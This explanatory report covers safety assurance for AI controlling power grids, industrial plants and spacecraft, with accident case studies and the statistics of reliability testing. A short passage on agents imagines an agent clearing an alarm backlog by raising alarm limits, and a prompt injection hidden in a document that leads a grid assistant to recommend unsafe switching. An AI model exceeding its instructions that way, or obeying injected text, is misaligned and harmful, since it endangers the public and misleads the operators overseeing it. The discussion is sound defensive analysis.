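# Safety assurance for AI systems that control critical infrastructure and spacecraft

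## What is being controlled, and what assurance means

Power grids, reactors, waterworks, industrial plants and spacecraft depend on automatic control. Computers read instruments, work out what needs to change, and move valves, breakers, pumps or thrusters, often many times a second. On the ground, the hardware and software that do this are called operational technology (OT). For decades, engineers have written out the rules these computers follow. Some operators now add learned components, parts of a control system whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists possible uses that include plant monitoring, systems that predict and maintain stability, and autonomous robots and vehicles.

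Safety assurance means justifying confidence, before and during use, that an AI system controlling critical infrastructure or a spacecraft is safe enough. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes this from making AI more reliable. A developer may halve a model's error rate and still have no assurance, because assurance requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound.

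### The control loop

The basic unit of all these systems is the control loop, as described in NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature or voltage, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor, applies the correction to the physical process. The sensor then measures the property again, and the cycle repeats. Loops can nest, with a slower supervisory loop supplying the set point for a faster one. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

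On a power grid, the quantity to watch is frequency. All the generators in an interconnected grid turn in step, at a speed that corresponds in North America to 60 cycles per second (60 hertz). When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the machines slow down and frequency falls. In the fast control loop, sensors on each generator detect the drop, and a device called a governor feeds in more energy. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a primer from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), also describes a slower loop, in which the body responsible for each area of the grid tracks a number called area control error. This number combines how far the flow of power to and from neighbouring areas departs from schedule with how much the area must contribute to holding frequency steady.

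Suppose an area must contribute 100 megawatts for every tenth of a hertz that frequency falls, and has no power sales or purchases scheduled. Frequency is 0.05 hertz low, so the area should be sending 50 megawatts to its neighbours. If the meters on the lines to those neighbours read zero, its area control error is minus 50 megawatts, and its operators or their software must raise generation.

A satellite that has to point a camera or an antenna runs the same kind of loop. Star trackers and gyroscopes measure which way it faces and how fast it is turning, and the controller sends commands to reaction wheels, small motor-driven flywheels. As a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other, because the total angular momentum cannot change. A wheel that reaches its top speed can give no further push in that direction, and magnetic coils or thrusters must then slow it down.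 A NASA survey of guidance and control hardware for small spacecraft describes wheel failure as common in many missions. Designers often fit a fourth wheel at an angle to the others so that the satellite can still turn, with less force, after losing one. Even with every part working, a controller could lose control of where the satellite points by driving the wheels to their limit at the wrong moment.

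### How much authority the AI holds

A learned component can be used in several places in these loops. Its most important property is its authority, meaning what it may do without a person's approval.

| Authority | On a grid | On a satellite | What stands between the AI's output and the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising an operator | Suggests a generating schedule for tomorrow | Warns that a wheel shows signs of wear | A person, who can reject the advice |
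| Setting targets for a conventional controller | Sends each power station a new output target | Chooses the direction in which to point | A controller with written rules and limits |
| Commanding equipment directly | Opens a breaker | Sets the force of each wheel | Only the checks that engineers have built around the AI |
| Acting as a general-purpose agent with access to control software | Writes and sends commands through control-room programs | Does the same through the ground station's programs | The permissions on the agent's account, and any checks downstream |

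The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a related scale in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. Level 1 covers AI that offers insight without affecting plant safety or control. At level 2, an algorithm makes recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. At level 3, the algorithm decides and operates under human supervision, and at level 4 it decides and operates without human intervention. The two scales do not match exactly. An AI that sets targets belongs at level 2 if an operator approves each target, and at level 3 or 4 if the targets go straight to the controller.

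High authority is not new. Reactor protection systems have long shut down reactors without human approval. The NRC calls this automation because the system takes a prescribed action when a measurement crosses a prescribed limit. It uses "autonomy" only for systems in which training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does.

An AI with little authority can still cause harm. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024), a joint paper of the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators, classifies AI systems by how autonomous they are and how much damage their failure could do. It gives the example of an AI that operates no equipment but studies maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends dropping some of the work. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can force the reactor to shut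 down, and the reactor's protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. For failures that matter to safety, the paper puts the dividing line at whether anyone can check the AI's output before it takes effect. A person may be able to verify a command to a valve in principle, but not in the time available.

General-purpose agents raise a further difficulty because their possible actions are hard to list. When an AI only sets an output target, an engineer can decide beforehand which numbers are acceptable. An agent built on a large language model can do whatever its software access permits, which may include rewriting alarm limits or control logic. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, written by the US and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) with partners in several other countries, places language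 models and agents mainly on business networks and narrower predictive models closer to the equipment. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can fabricate plausible but false answers. Developers also usually build some randomness into these models, so the same input may give different outputs, whereas Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour among the stringent requirements of critical infrastructure.

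### The vocabulary of safety

In safety engineering, harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so a reactor meltdown and a car crash can be compared on one scale. No system is free of risk. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety as risk below the level that society will tolerate. That level depends on the setting. People accept more risk from an aircraft in military service than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers.

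Engineers look for hazards by going through a design and asking what would happen if a given output were late, wrong, or missing. They change the design in response, and the changes introduce new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system, which reduces the danger of fire but requires its designers to ask what happens when it fails.

A safety function exists to prevent or limit a specific hazard. In a chemical plant, it might monitor the pressure in a vessel and shut the feed valve if the pressure exceeds a preset threshold. This brings the plant to a safe state, a condition in which it can stay without causing harm. NIST notes that the equipment that performs these functions is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a fault in the control system does not disable the protection, although some newer products combine the two.

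Engineers grade safety functions by how dependable they must be, using safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. Each level sets a maximum failure rate. Higher levels usually require more redundancy, stricter limits on design and operation, and more testing. As examples, the National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights at a junction and SIL 4 for a modern aircraft's flight-control computers.

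The consequences of a learned component's mistakes depend on which side of this division it falls. If it tunes production while a conventional safety function guards the pressure, its mistakes waste product and trigger the safety function more often, whereas mistakes in performing the safety function itself remove the protection.

Any claim to safety is limited to the system's operating domain, which is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed the system and shown that it works. For a grid controller, this might be a certain range of demand, weather and network layout. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It divides one broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence people can examine, such as a test record or a calculation. The setting is essential. *Where AI Assurance Might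 Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because the hazards lie in the world around the software.

Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, while security concerns the harm the environment, including an attacker, may do to the system. A security breach can cause a safety failure, as when an intruder changes an alarm threshold and a tank overflows. Security measures can also conflict with safety. For example, a login screen that keeps strangers out may delay an operator in an emergency. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

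### Why software assurance does not carry over

For conventional software in critical systems, engineers first write requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world and which hazards it must avoid. A specification then states how the system will do this, and programmers turn the specification into code. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, reviewers must then establish that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any code with no requirement behind it does no harm. Such code is common; for example, a program that needs a few trigonometric functions may include a whole mathematical library.

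For the pressure vessel, the requirement might be to shut the feed valve within two seconds once pressure passes 12 bar. The specification might call for reading three sensors every tenth of a second and using the middle value. The code is then a few lines long, and a reviewer can trace each line to the sentence that explains why it is there. If the limit falls to 11 bar, a programmer changes one number and can find out what else depends on it.

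A neural network has no such line. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic that use adjustable numbers called parameters. A large vision system has millions or billions of them. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples, scores its errors, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the score. The resulting behaviour is spread over all the parameters, so no single one holds the 12-bar limit, and retraining the network to correct one mistake may alter its response to other inputs. A reviewer can still inspect the program that runs the network, but that program only multiplies and adds, so finding it faultless does not show that the network behaves correctly.

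The specification is also missing or incomplete. Developers often use machine learning because nobody can write the rule down, so training examples take its place. The National Academies stress that even a perfect score on those examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on new ones. A learned component is least trustworthy under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in its training data, and existing methods have trouble recognising when this has happened.

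According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that were wrong or missing. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Writing good requirements is just as hard for a learned component, and engineers can no longer count on the verification step that worked so well for conventional software.

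This argument applies more to some components than to others. Much of the National Academies' discussion concerns cameras, whose images contain so many pixels that it is hard to define which situations the training data cover. A controller that reads a dozen gauges is an easier case, and for some small networks mathematicians can prove useful properties. General-purpose models are harder than either, because their developers do not know where customers will use them and so cannot analyse the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application must do that analysis.

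Engineers disagree about how to assure the safety of systems with learned components. One approach tries to make the learned component itself trustworthy through careful training and examination. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to rely on the learned component as little as possible and to surround it with simpler mechanisms that can overrule it. They concede that the two approaches overlap, since a mechanism that has to recognise an obstacle may itself need a learned component.

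### What infrastructure and spacecraft share, and where they differ

In both critical infrastructure and spacecraft, a wrong output has physical effects that restarting the computer will not undo. Equipment in both also stays in service for a long time. NIST puts the usual life of operational technology (OT) components at 10 to 15 years, against three to five for office computers, and some OT systems last more than 20. Operators must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and they test each software change before installing it. Frequent retraining of a learned component is hard to fit into that routine, but without retraining, the plant may slowly change from the one the component was trained on.

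Dangerous conditions are rare in both critical infrastructure and spacecraft, so AI systems have few examples of them to train on. Years of records from a well-run plant show mostly normal operation and very few emergencies. CISA and ASD's ACSC list capturing such safety-related cases as one of the difficulties of assembling good industrial data.

Infrastructure is easier to repair than spacecraft. A utility can send a crew to a failed substation, even if some sites are hard to reach, whereas most spacecraft never receive a visit after launch. Engineers can often send a spacecraft new software, provided the fault has not cut off the radio or left the antenna pointing the wrong way.

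A person can approve an AI system's commands only when there is time to review them. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so nobody on Earth can approve a command during a landing. Grid operators are close to their equipment, but the fastest control loops run in milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve each action. In both settings, a person can check the output for slower decisions, such as tomorrow's generating schedule or next week's observations.

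Safe states vary even more, among systems on Earth as well as among spacecraft. Many chemical processes can stop, and a nuclear reactor can shut down, though its fuel still needs cooling. A power grid has no safe off state because a blackout is itself harmful. NIST describes how the loss of one communications network could take a large generator offline and start a cascade of failures that reaches water treatment, refineries and pipelines. Many satellites can turn their solar panels to the Sun, suspend other work and wait for instructions, but a lander cannot pause halfway through its descent.

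Infrastructure and spacecraft also differ in whom a failure harms. A failure at a plant or on a grid can injure workers, neighbours and customers who had no part in the decision to use AI. The loss of an uncrewed probe mostly affects the agency that built it and the scientists who wanted its data, so the agency is freer to accept risks that a utility could not. The agency has less freedom when the spacecraft carries a crew or flies in a crowded orbit, where debris from a collision endangers other operators' satellites.

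## What accidents and operating records show about how these systems fail

As of December 2026, no publicly known investigation has traced an accident on a power grid, in an industrial plant or on a spacecraft to a learned component that was controlling it. The most detailed accident reports concern conventional automation, which follows rules that programmers wrote. These reports are still useful because many of the problems they describe were outside those rules. Instruments gave wrong readings, backups had the same fault as the systems they backed up, and people did not know that their software had stopped working. A learned component would depend on the same kinds of instruments, backups and people.

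### The alarm failure in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some places had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the US cost at $4 billion to $10 billion. The sequence of events began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran part of the grid.

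FirstEnergy's operators relied on an alarm program because nobody can watch every measurement on a grid at once. The program compared incoming data with preset limits and alerted them when, for example, a line carried too much power or a breaker opened. At about 14:14 the program stalled while handling one alarm, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server that ran it failed. A backup server took over automatically, as designed, but it received the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later.

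With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took as long as 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. The servers had automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the first server at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every expected program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms had come back, and learned only at 15:42 that they had not.

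Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines failed between 15:05 and 15:42, each after touching an overgrown tree. They were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring grid operators telephoned with warnings. When one reported that a shared line had briefly tripped, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant and did not investigate why FirstEnergy's own displays did not match it. The wider collapse began a few minutes after 16:00.

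The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the software fault as buried in four million lines of code. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributes the blackout to what people and organisations did or neglected to do, such as failing to keep trees clear of power lines. The alarm failure deprived the operators of more than an hour in which they could have responded, but it did not knock out any power lines.

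The failure involved no learned component, but FirstEnergy's staff made a mistake that is just as easy to make with one. They checked that the alarm program was running, but not whether it still raised alarms. A learned fault detector can run normally, pass every software check and still report no faults because conditions have moved away from its training data. Staff can detect this by testing it with a known fault.

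### DART's collision with its target

In April 2005 NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology), a spacecraft unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name. It was meant to approach an old satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it without human help. DART followed pre-programmed logic and had no learned component. Its designers gave it no way to receive commands from the ground, which they considered fitting for a demonstration of autonomy. About 11 hours into its 24-hour mission, DART collided with MUBLCOM.

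NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the collision to navigation. The software kept a running estimate of DART's position and speed and corrected it with measurements. In simplified form, such a correction is:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

DART's software used a gain, a number between 0 and 1, to set how much weight it gave a measurement relative to its own estimate. If the two drifted too far apart, the software discarded its estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver. That receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, an error that adds up to 108 metres in three minutes if nothing corrects it. The gain was too low to correct the estimate, so the calculation diverged and reset about every three minutes throughout the mission, and DART burned propellant correcting errors that existed only in its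 calculations.

The developers had missed several chances to catch this. They knew about the receiver fault but never installed the software fix. Their simulator assumed a receiver that measured speed perfectly. The navigation software was required to tolerate errors of up to 2 metres per second, but it could not handle an error of less than 1 metre per second. The team had also lowered the gain late in development without proper testing. Investigators later used the pre-flight test data to show that the original gain would have broken the cycle.

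At close range, DART was supposed to start measuring its distance from MUBLCOM with a laser sensor. The switch would happen only if DART flew through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, around a point 200 metres behind the target. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. The sensor kept supplying MUBLCOM's direction but never its distance, so DART steered accurately towards the satellite without a reliable measure of how far away it was.

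DART also had a collision-avoidance function, but it used the same navigation data as the guidance system. It activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before impact and could not prevent the collision. At impact, DART was closing on MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating. Ground staff had seen the propellant running down but could not intervene. MUBLCOM survived and returned to service. DART, which had cost $110 million, met none of its 14 requirements for close-range operations.

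AI control systems can fail in the same way as collision avoidance. Engineers may pair a learned controller with a runtime monitor, a simpler mechanism that checks the controller's commands and can block them. If the monitor reads the same faulty sensor as the controller, it will approve the wrong command.

### ESA's manoeuvre to avoid a Starlink satellite

In late August 2019, the US Air Force warned that Aeolus, a European Space Agency (ESA) satellite, might collide with Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's first 60 Starlink satellites. The predicted encounter was at 11:02 UTC on 2 September. According to *SOS SOS SOS* (EEAS, 2019), a timeline from the European Union's diplomatic service, ESA contacted the Starlink team by 28 August and learned that it did not plan to act. The following evening, the estimated collision probability passed 1 in 10,000, ESA's threshold for moving a satellite. ESA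 decided on 1 September to move Aeolus, and the satellite began firing its thrusters less than an hour before the predicted encounter.

According to SpaceX's account, published by the space magazine ROOM (2019), the probability of a collision was about 1 in 50,000 when the two teams last exchanged emails on 28 August, and both had concluded that neither satellite needed to move. Later updates raised the probability to 0.00169, or about 1 in 590. SpaceX said a bug in its paging system kept the operator on call from seeing the messages about the increase.

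CTV News' *European Space Agency blinks in game of cosmic chicken* (2019) describes ESA's manoeuvre as manual. The failure was in communication between two organisations that relied on email and a pager. No learned component was involved, and the two satellites did not dodge into each other's path. ESA's *Predicted near miss between Aeolus and Starlink 44* (2019) explains that such encounters will become more frequent as operators launch constellations of hundreds or thousands of satellites. More close approaches will then involve two craft that can both manoeuvre, whereas a dead satellite or a piece of debris stays on its course.

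ESA responded by calling for automated collision avoidance, as *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver* reported. Automation would remove the dependence on a pager but could create a new conflict. Suppose two satellites are due to meet at the same height, and each plans its manoeuvre using the other's last published orbit. If both climb by 300 metres, they may still meet higher up, even though each program followed its own rules. To prevent this, operators have to agree in advance which satellite moves, or exchange plans before either moves. In 2019, SpaceX's decision to stay put at least gave ESA a predictable path to avoid.

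### How learned components can fail

The literature on learned components describes failure mechanisms more often than accidents. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 226 sources on the security of frontier AI (large general-purpose models and the agents built on them) in critical infrastructure. Of these, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attackers and defenders, and only 23 with failures that spread from one system to another. The reviewers warn that these counts reflect how much people have published on a subject, not how often incidents happen. They also excluded safety failures unrelated to security, so the review would not cover a pump controller that merely became inaccurate.

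**Distribution shift and drift.** A learned component can fail abruptly when conditions fall outside its training data, such as in a record heatwave. It can also lose accuracy gradually. For example, as a pump wears, the same command moves slightly less water each month, but no single day's error is large enough to trigger an alarm. Retraining on recent data may hide the problem, because the model then treats the worn pump as normal. CISA and ASD's ACSC call this gradual loss of accuracy "model drift" and note that changes to a production process can also affect a model's performance.

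Conventional engineering has the same weakness. FirstEnergy had calculated how much power many of its lines could carry by assuming that a wind of 1.9 metres per second would cool them. On the afternoon of the blackout, the wind in parts of the Akron area was no more than 0.6 metres per second, so the assumption was wrong there, although trees rather than heat caused the line failures that day.

A controller can fail because its objective omits a constraint. Controllers trained by trial and error learn to raise a numerical score. If the score for a cooling plant counts only electricity, the controller may save power by switching pumps on and off dozens of times an hour, which wears out the motors. Engineers can add a penalty for each start, but only if they foresee the problem. Thapa and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves well in training but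 turns out to pursue a different goal in use. For example, a controller might learn to follow a gauge that happened to track the water level throughout training, and keep following it after the gauge stops matching the level. DART's sphere was a hand-written example of an incomplete objective because its designers had not adequately provided for a near miss.

**Faulty or falsified sensor data.** A controller can respond correctly to a reading and still do harm if the reading is wrong. DART's speed error was well within the range its requirements allowed, so a simple check for implausible values would have missed it. FirstEnergy's flat-lined charts showed values that had been correct but were out of date. An attacker can exploit the same weakness without tampering with the controller, for instance by replaying yesterday's normal readings while a tank overflows.

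**Common-cause failure.** Engineers install backups on the assumption that a component and its backup will rarely fail together. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million. If instead 5 per cent of failures come from a cause that disables both pumps, they fail together about once in 20,000 demands, or fifty times as often. Two copies of the same neural network are worse, because a misleading input produces the same mistake in both. FirstEnergy's backup server failed in a similar way after it inherited the stalled program.

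The problem grows when many sites run the same model. A grid can usually absorb the loss of one power station, but a bad update to a shared model could disrupt twenty at once. Thapa and colleagues note that organisations that look independent may rely on the same model, software library or update service. They say few operators can list all these dependencies, because the tools for doing so are immature.

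**Cascades through connected networks.** In the 2003 blackout, each failed line increased the load on its neighbours. Learned components can add steps to such a cascade. For example, a faulty demand forecast may lead a scheduler to commit too few generators, overloading some lines until protective relays disconnect them. Automatic controllers can also amplify a disturbance by reacting to one another, as when hundreds of batteries respond to the same dip in voltage, overshoot together, and then all reverse.

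Thapa and colleagues argue that AI-related cascades could spread at the speed of software, while physical failures take hours and leave operators time to respond, though they describe the evidence on AI-related cascades as sparse. Physical failures can also spread within minutes. In the 2003 blackout, Ohio's operators had more than an hour to respond, but after a fourth high-voltage line failed at 16:05:57, the north-eastern grid broke into separate islands in about six minutes.

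**Operators can lose skill or trust the system too much.** Automation leaves operators with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine work that keeps them in practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators may lose the ability to run equipment manually and may miss safety-critical information that the AI has missed. They also warn that frequent false alarms distract people and cause further mistakes. FirstEnergy's operators had good reason for their misplaced trust, because an absence of alarms had usually meant that the grid was healthy, and nothing on their screens showed that this had changed. Laboratory experiments with operators can measure these effects more directly than accident reports can.

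Investigators of the 2003 blackout had telephone transcripts, operators' logs and the times of line failures to the second. DART's investigators had no wreckage, but they could examine its code and telemetry and test the effect of a different gain. To reconstruct what a learned component did, investigators need the exact version of the model and every input it received. If its output is partly random, they also need a record of that output. Without these, they may be unable to tell whether the sensor or the model was at fault.

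An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said in October 2026 that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding, but it is consistent with a warning from CISA and ASD's ACSC that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce, even where regulations require one.

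**Agents that exceed their instructions.** People give agents instructions in ordinary language, which leaves many limits unstated, and often give them more access than the task needs. An agent told to clear a backlog of alarms before the next shift might do so by raising the alarm limits. An agent may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a maintenance ticket or manual (prompt injection). Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which someone tampers with a document that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. No public accident investigation of a grid, plant or spacecraft has described a real equivalent.

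### Further ways to fail in space

Radiation can corrupt a learned component after it has passed every test. A charged particle passing through a memory chip can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, which engineers call a bit flip. The effect depends on which bit changes. If a network stores the parameter 0.5 in the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit alters it by less than one ten-millionth, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 170 trillion trillion trillion. The network continues to run in either case. Large networks occupy a lot of memory, which makes a hit more likely. Designers can use memory that detects and corrects errors, and researchers deliberately flip bits in laboratory tests to see which ones matter.

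Communication delay makes it harder to rescue a spacecraft as well as to approve its commands. When Mars is farthest from Earth, even an immediate correction arrives about 44 minutes after a fault began, because the signal has to travel both ways. By then the spacecraft may be in a different state from the one engineers saw. An onboard controller therefore has to keep the spacecraft safe without help for at least that long. DART had no way to receive commands, so engineers could not rescue it either, even though it was in Earth orbit, where delay was not the obstacle.

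A spacecraft may also be unable to reach a safe state when it needs one. Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA probe built to study water on the Moon, launched on 26 February 2025 and lost contact the next day. NASA's *LTB Anomaly Review Board DPMC Briefing* (2026) reports that its solar panels pointed away from the Sun and that it became cold, short of power and unable to control its orientation. It could not make the early course corrections needed to reach its planned orbit around the Moon. NASA listened for a signal until July 2025 and then began closing the mission down. Turning the panels back to the Sun takes power, so a controller, learned or conventional, has to begin that turn while the batteries can still support it.

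### The present record and its gaps

Regulators are only beginning to find out where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York launched an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) describes the reporting order as one of the first of its kind in the United States. Utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and what type of model they use, such as conventional machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days. Utilities already use AI for inspections, outage management and customer service. The concerns of the state's utility commission include privacy and models that fabricate information.

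In March 2026, the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) announced a similar exercise and asked electricity, gas and larger water companies to take part. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many systems are in use and what they do. Such inventories can provide that information, though they do not measure safety.

The absence of an accident traced to a learned controller is therefore weak evidence. The number of such accidents that the public record should contain is roughly:

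accidents per year of use × years of use × chance that someone identifies the cause × chance that someone publishes it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that learned controllers cause one accident per 1,000 years of use, and that all those with enough authority to do harm have run for a combined 500 years. If investigators identify the cause of half the accidents and publish half of those findings, the expected number of recorded accidents is 0.125. Assuming that accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance that none are on record is 88 per cent. If the controllers caused accidents ten times as often, that chance would still be 29 per cent.

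No one knows how often operators give AI high authority, or how often investigators recognize its part in an accident, but there are reasons to think both are rare. Most of the uses that New York's regulators describe involve no direct control of equipment, but according to CISA and ASD's ACSC, some modern industrial controllers run small trained models for tasks such as balancing loads and keeping equipment in a known safe state. Where AI only gives advice, its part in an accident is easy to miss. Investigators who find a worn turbine bearing may never learn that a model had recommended postponing the inspection.

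The empty record suggests that AI in its present roles does not often cause disasters on the scale of the 2003 blackout, since public inquiries would probably have uncovered at least one by now. It says little about whether the same systems would be safe with direct control, because people and conventional limits currently stop many of their mistakes from reaching the equipment. Records of those interventions would be more informative than accident reports, since rejected recommendations and blocked commands are much more common than accidents. The News International does not mention such records among the things New York's utilities must report.

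## How much safety testing can establish

An operator who wants stronger evidence than the absence of past accidents can run a system under observation and count its failures. But even a run with no failures is consistent with many failure rates, including some that are far too high to accept for the most critical functions.

### Target rates and the 3/T rule

The safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508 set the targets for such a test. For a safety function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the probability of failure on each demand. For one that acts often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour.

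| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

The "needed" columns show roughly how much testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a function meets the upper limit of its band. They follow from a short calculation. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is:

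P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours of testing is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/T per hour.

Bounding the failure rate at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for SIL 1, requires 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. That would take one unit 34 years, or 100 units about four months. A bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit. A single failure in a test of T hours raises the bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the SIL 1 test would have to continue to about 474,000 hours.

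Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95 per cent confidence means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that a system that passes is 95 per cent likely to have a failure rate within the bound, because if a manufacturer submitted only designs that exceed the bound, every design that passed would exceed it too.

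*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) points out that IEC 61508 does not specify how confident anyone should be that a system meets its safety integrity level (SIL). Showing a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free demands at 95 per cent confidence, but 4,602 at 99 per cent.

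### The 1993 arguments

Two 1993 papers argued that testing could not show that a system met the strictest safety targets. Both discussed civil aircraft, for which a common requirement was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, there would be about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

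Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure.

They then asked whether debugging could shorten the wait. Reliability growth models predict a corrected program's reliability from the fall in its failure rate after each repair. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take hundreds of thousands of years.

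Butler and Finelli's figures give shorter testing times for systems that make decisions infrequently. A program that makes one decision a day could meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because such programs are not usually real-time systems, and slower programs usually take longer to run each test. The case is still relevant to software that plans the next day's generating schedule, provided that engineers can produce realistic test days and recognise a bad schedule.

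Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand clean hours thus give an even chance of a thousand more, but only a 9 per cent chance of ten thousand more.

Other evidence helped less than they had hoped. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, a similar calculation gives the eleventh a 92 per cent chance of success, far short of what a critical system needs. Backup programs written by separate teams also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for every team. The researchers concluded that very high confidence after a feasible test requires very strong, well-founded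 confidence beforehand.

Later writers often credited the 1993 paper with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini reject that reading in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They add that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that confidence in the results then depends on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that judges each result is correct.

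Testing can support a modest reliability target, as it did at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, the station's designers first required the software-based protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. The regulators accepted the revised figure, and extensive testing after licensing supported it with high confidence.

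### Adding prior knowledge

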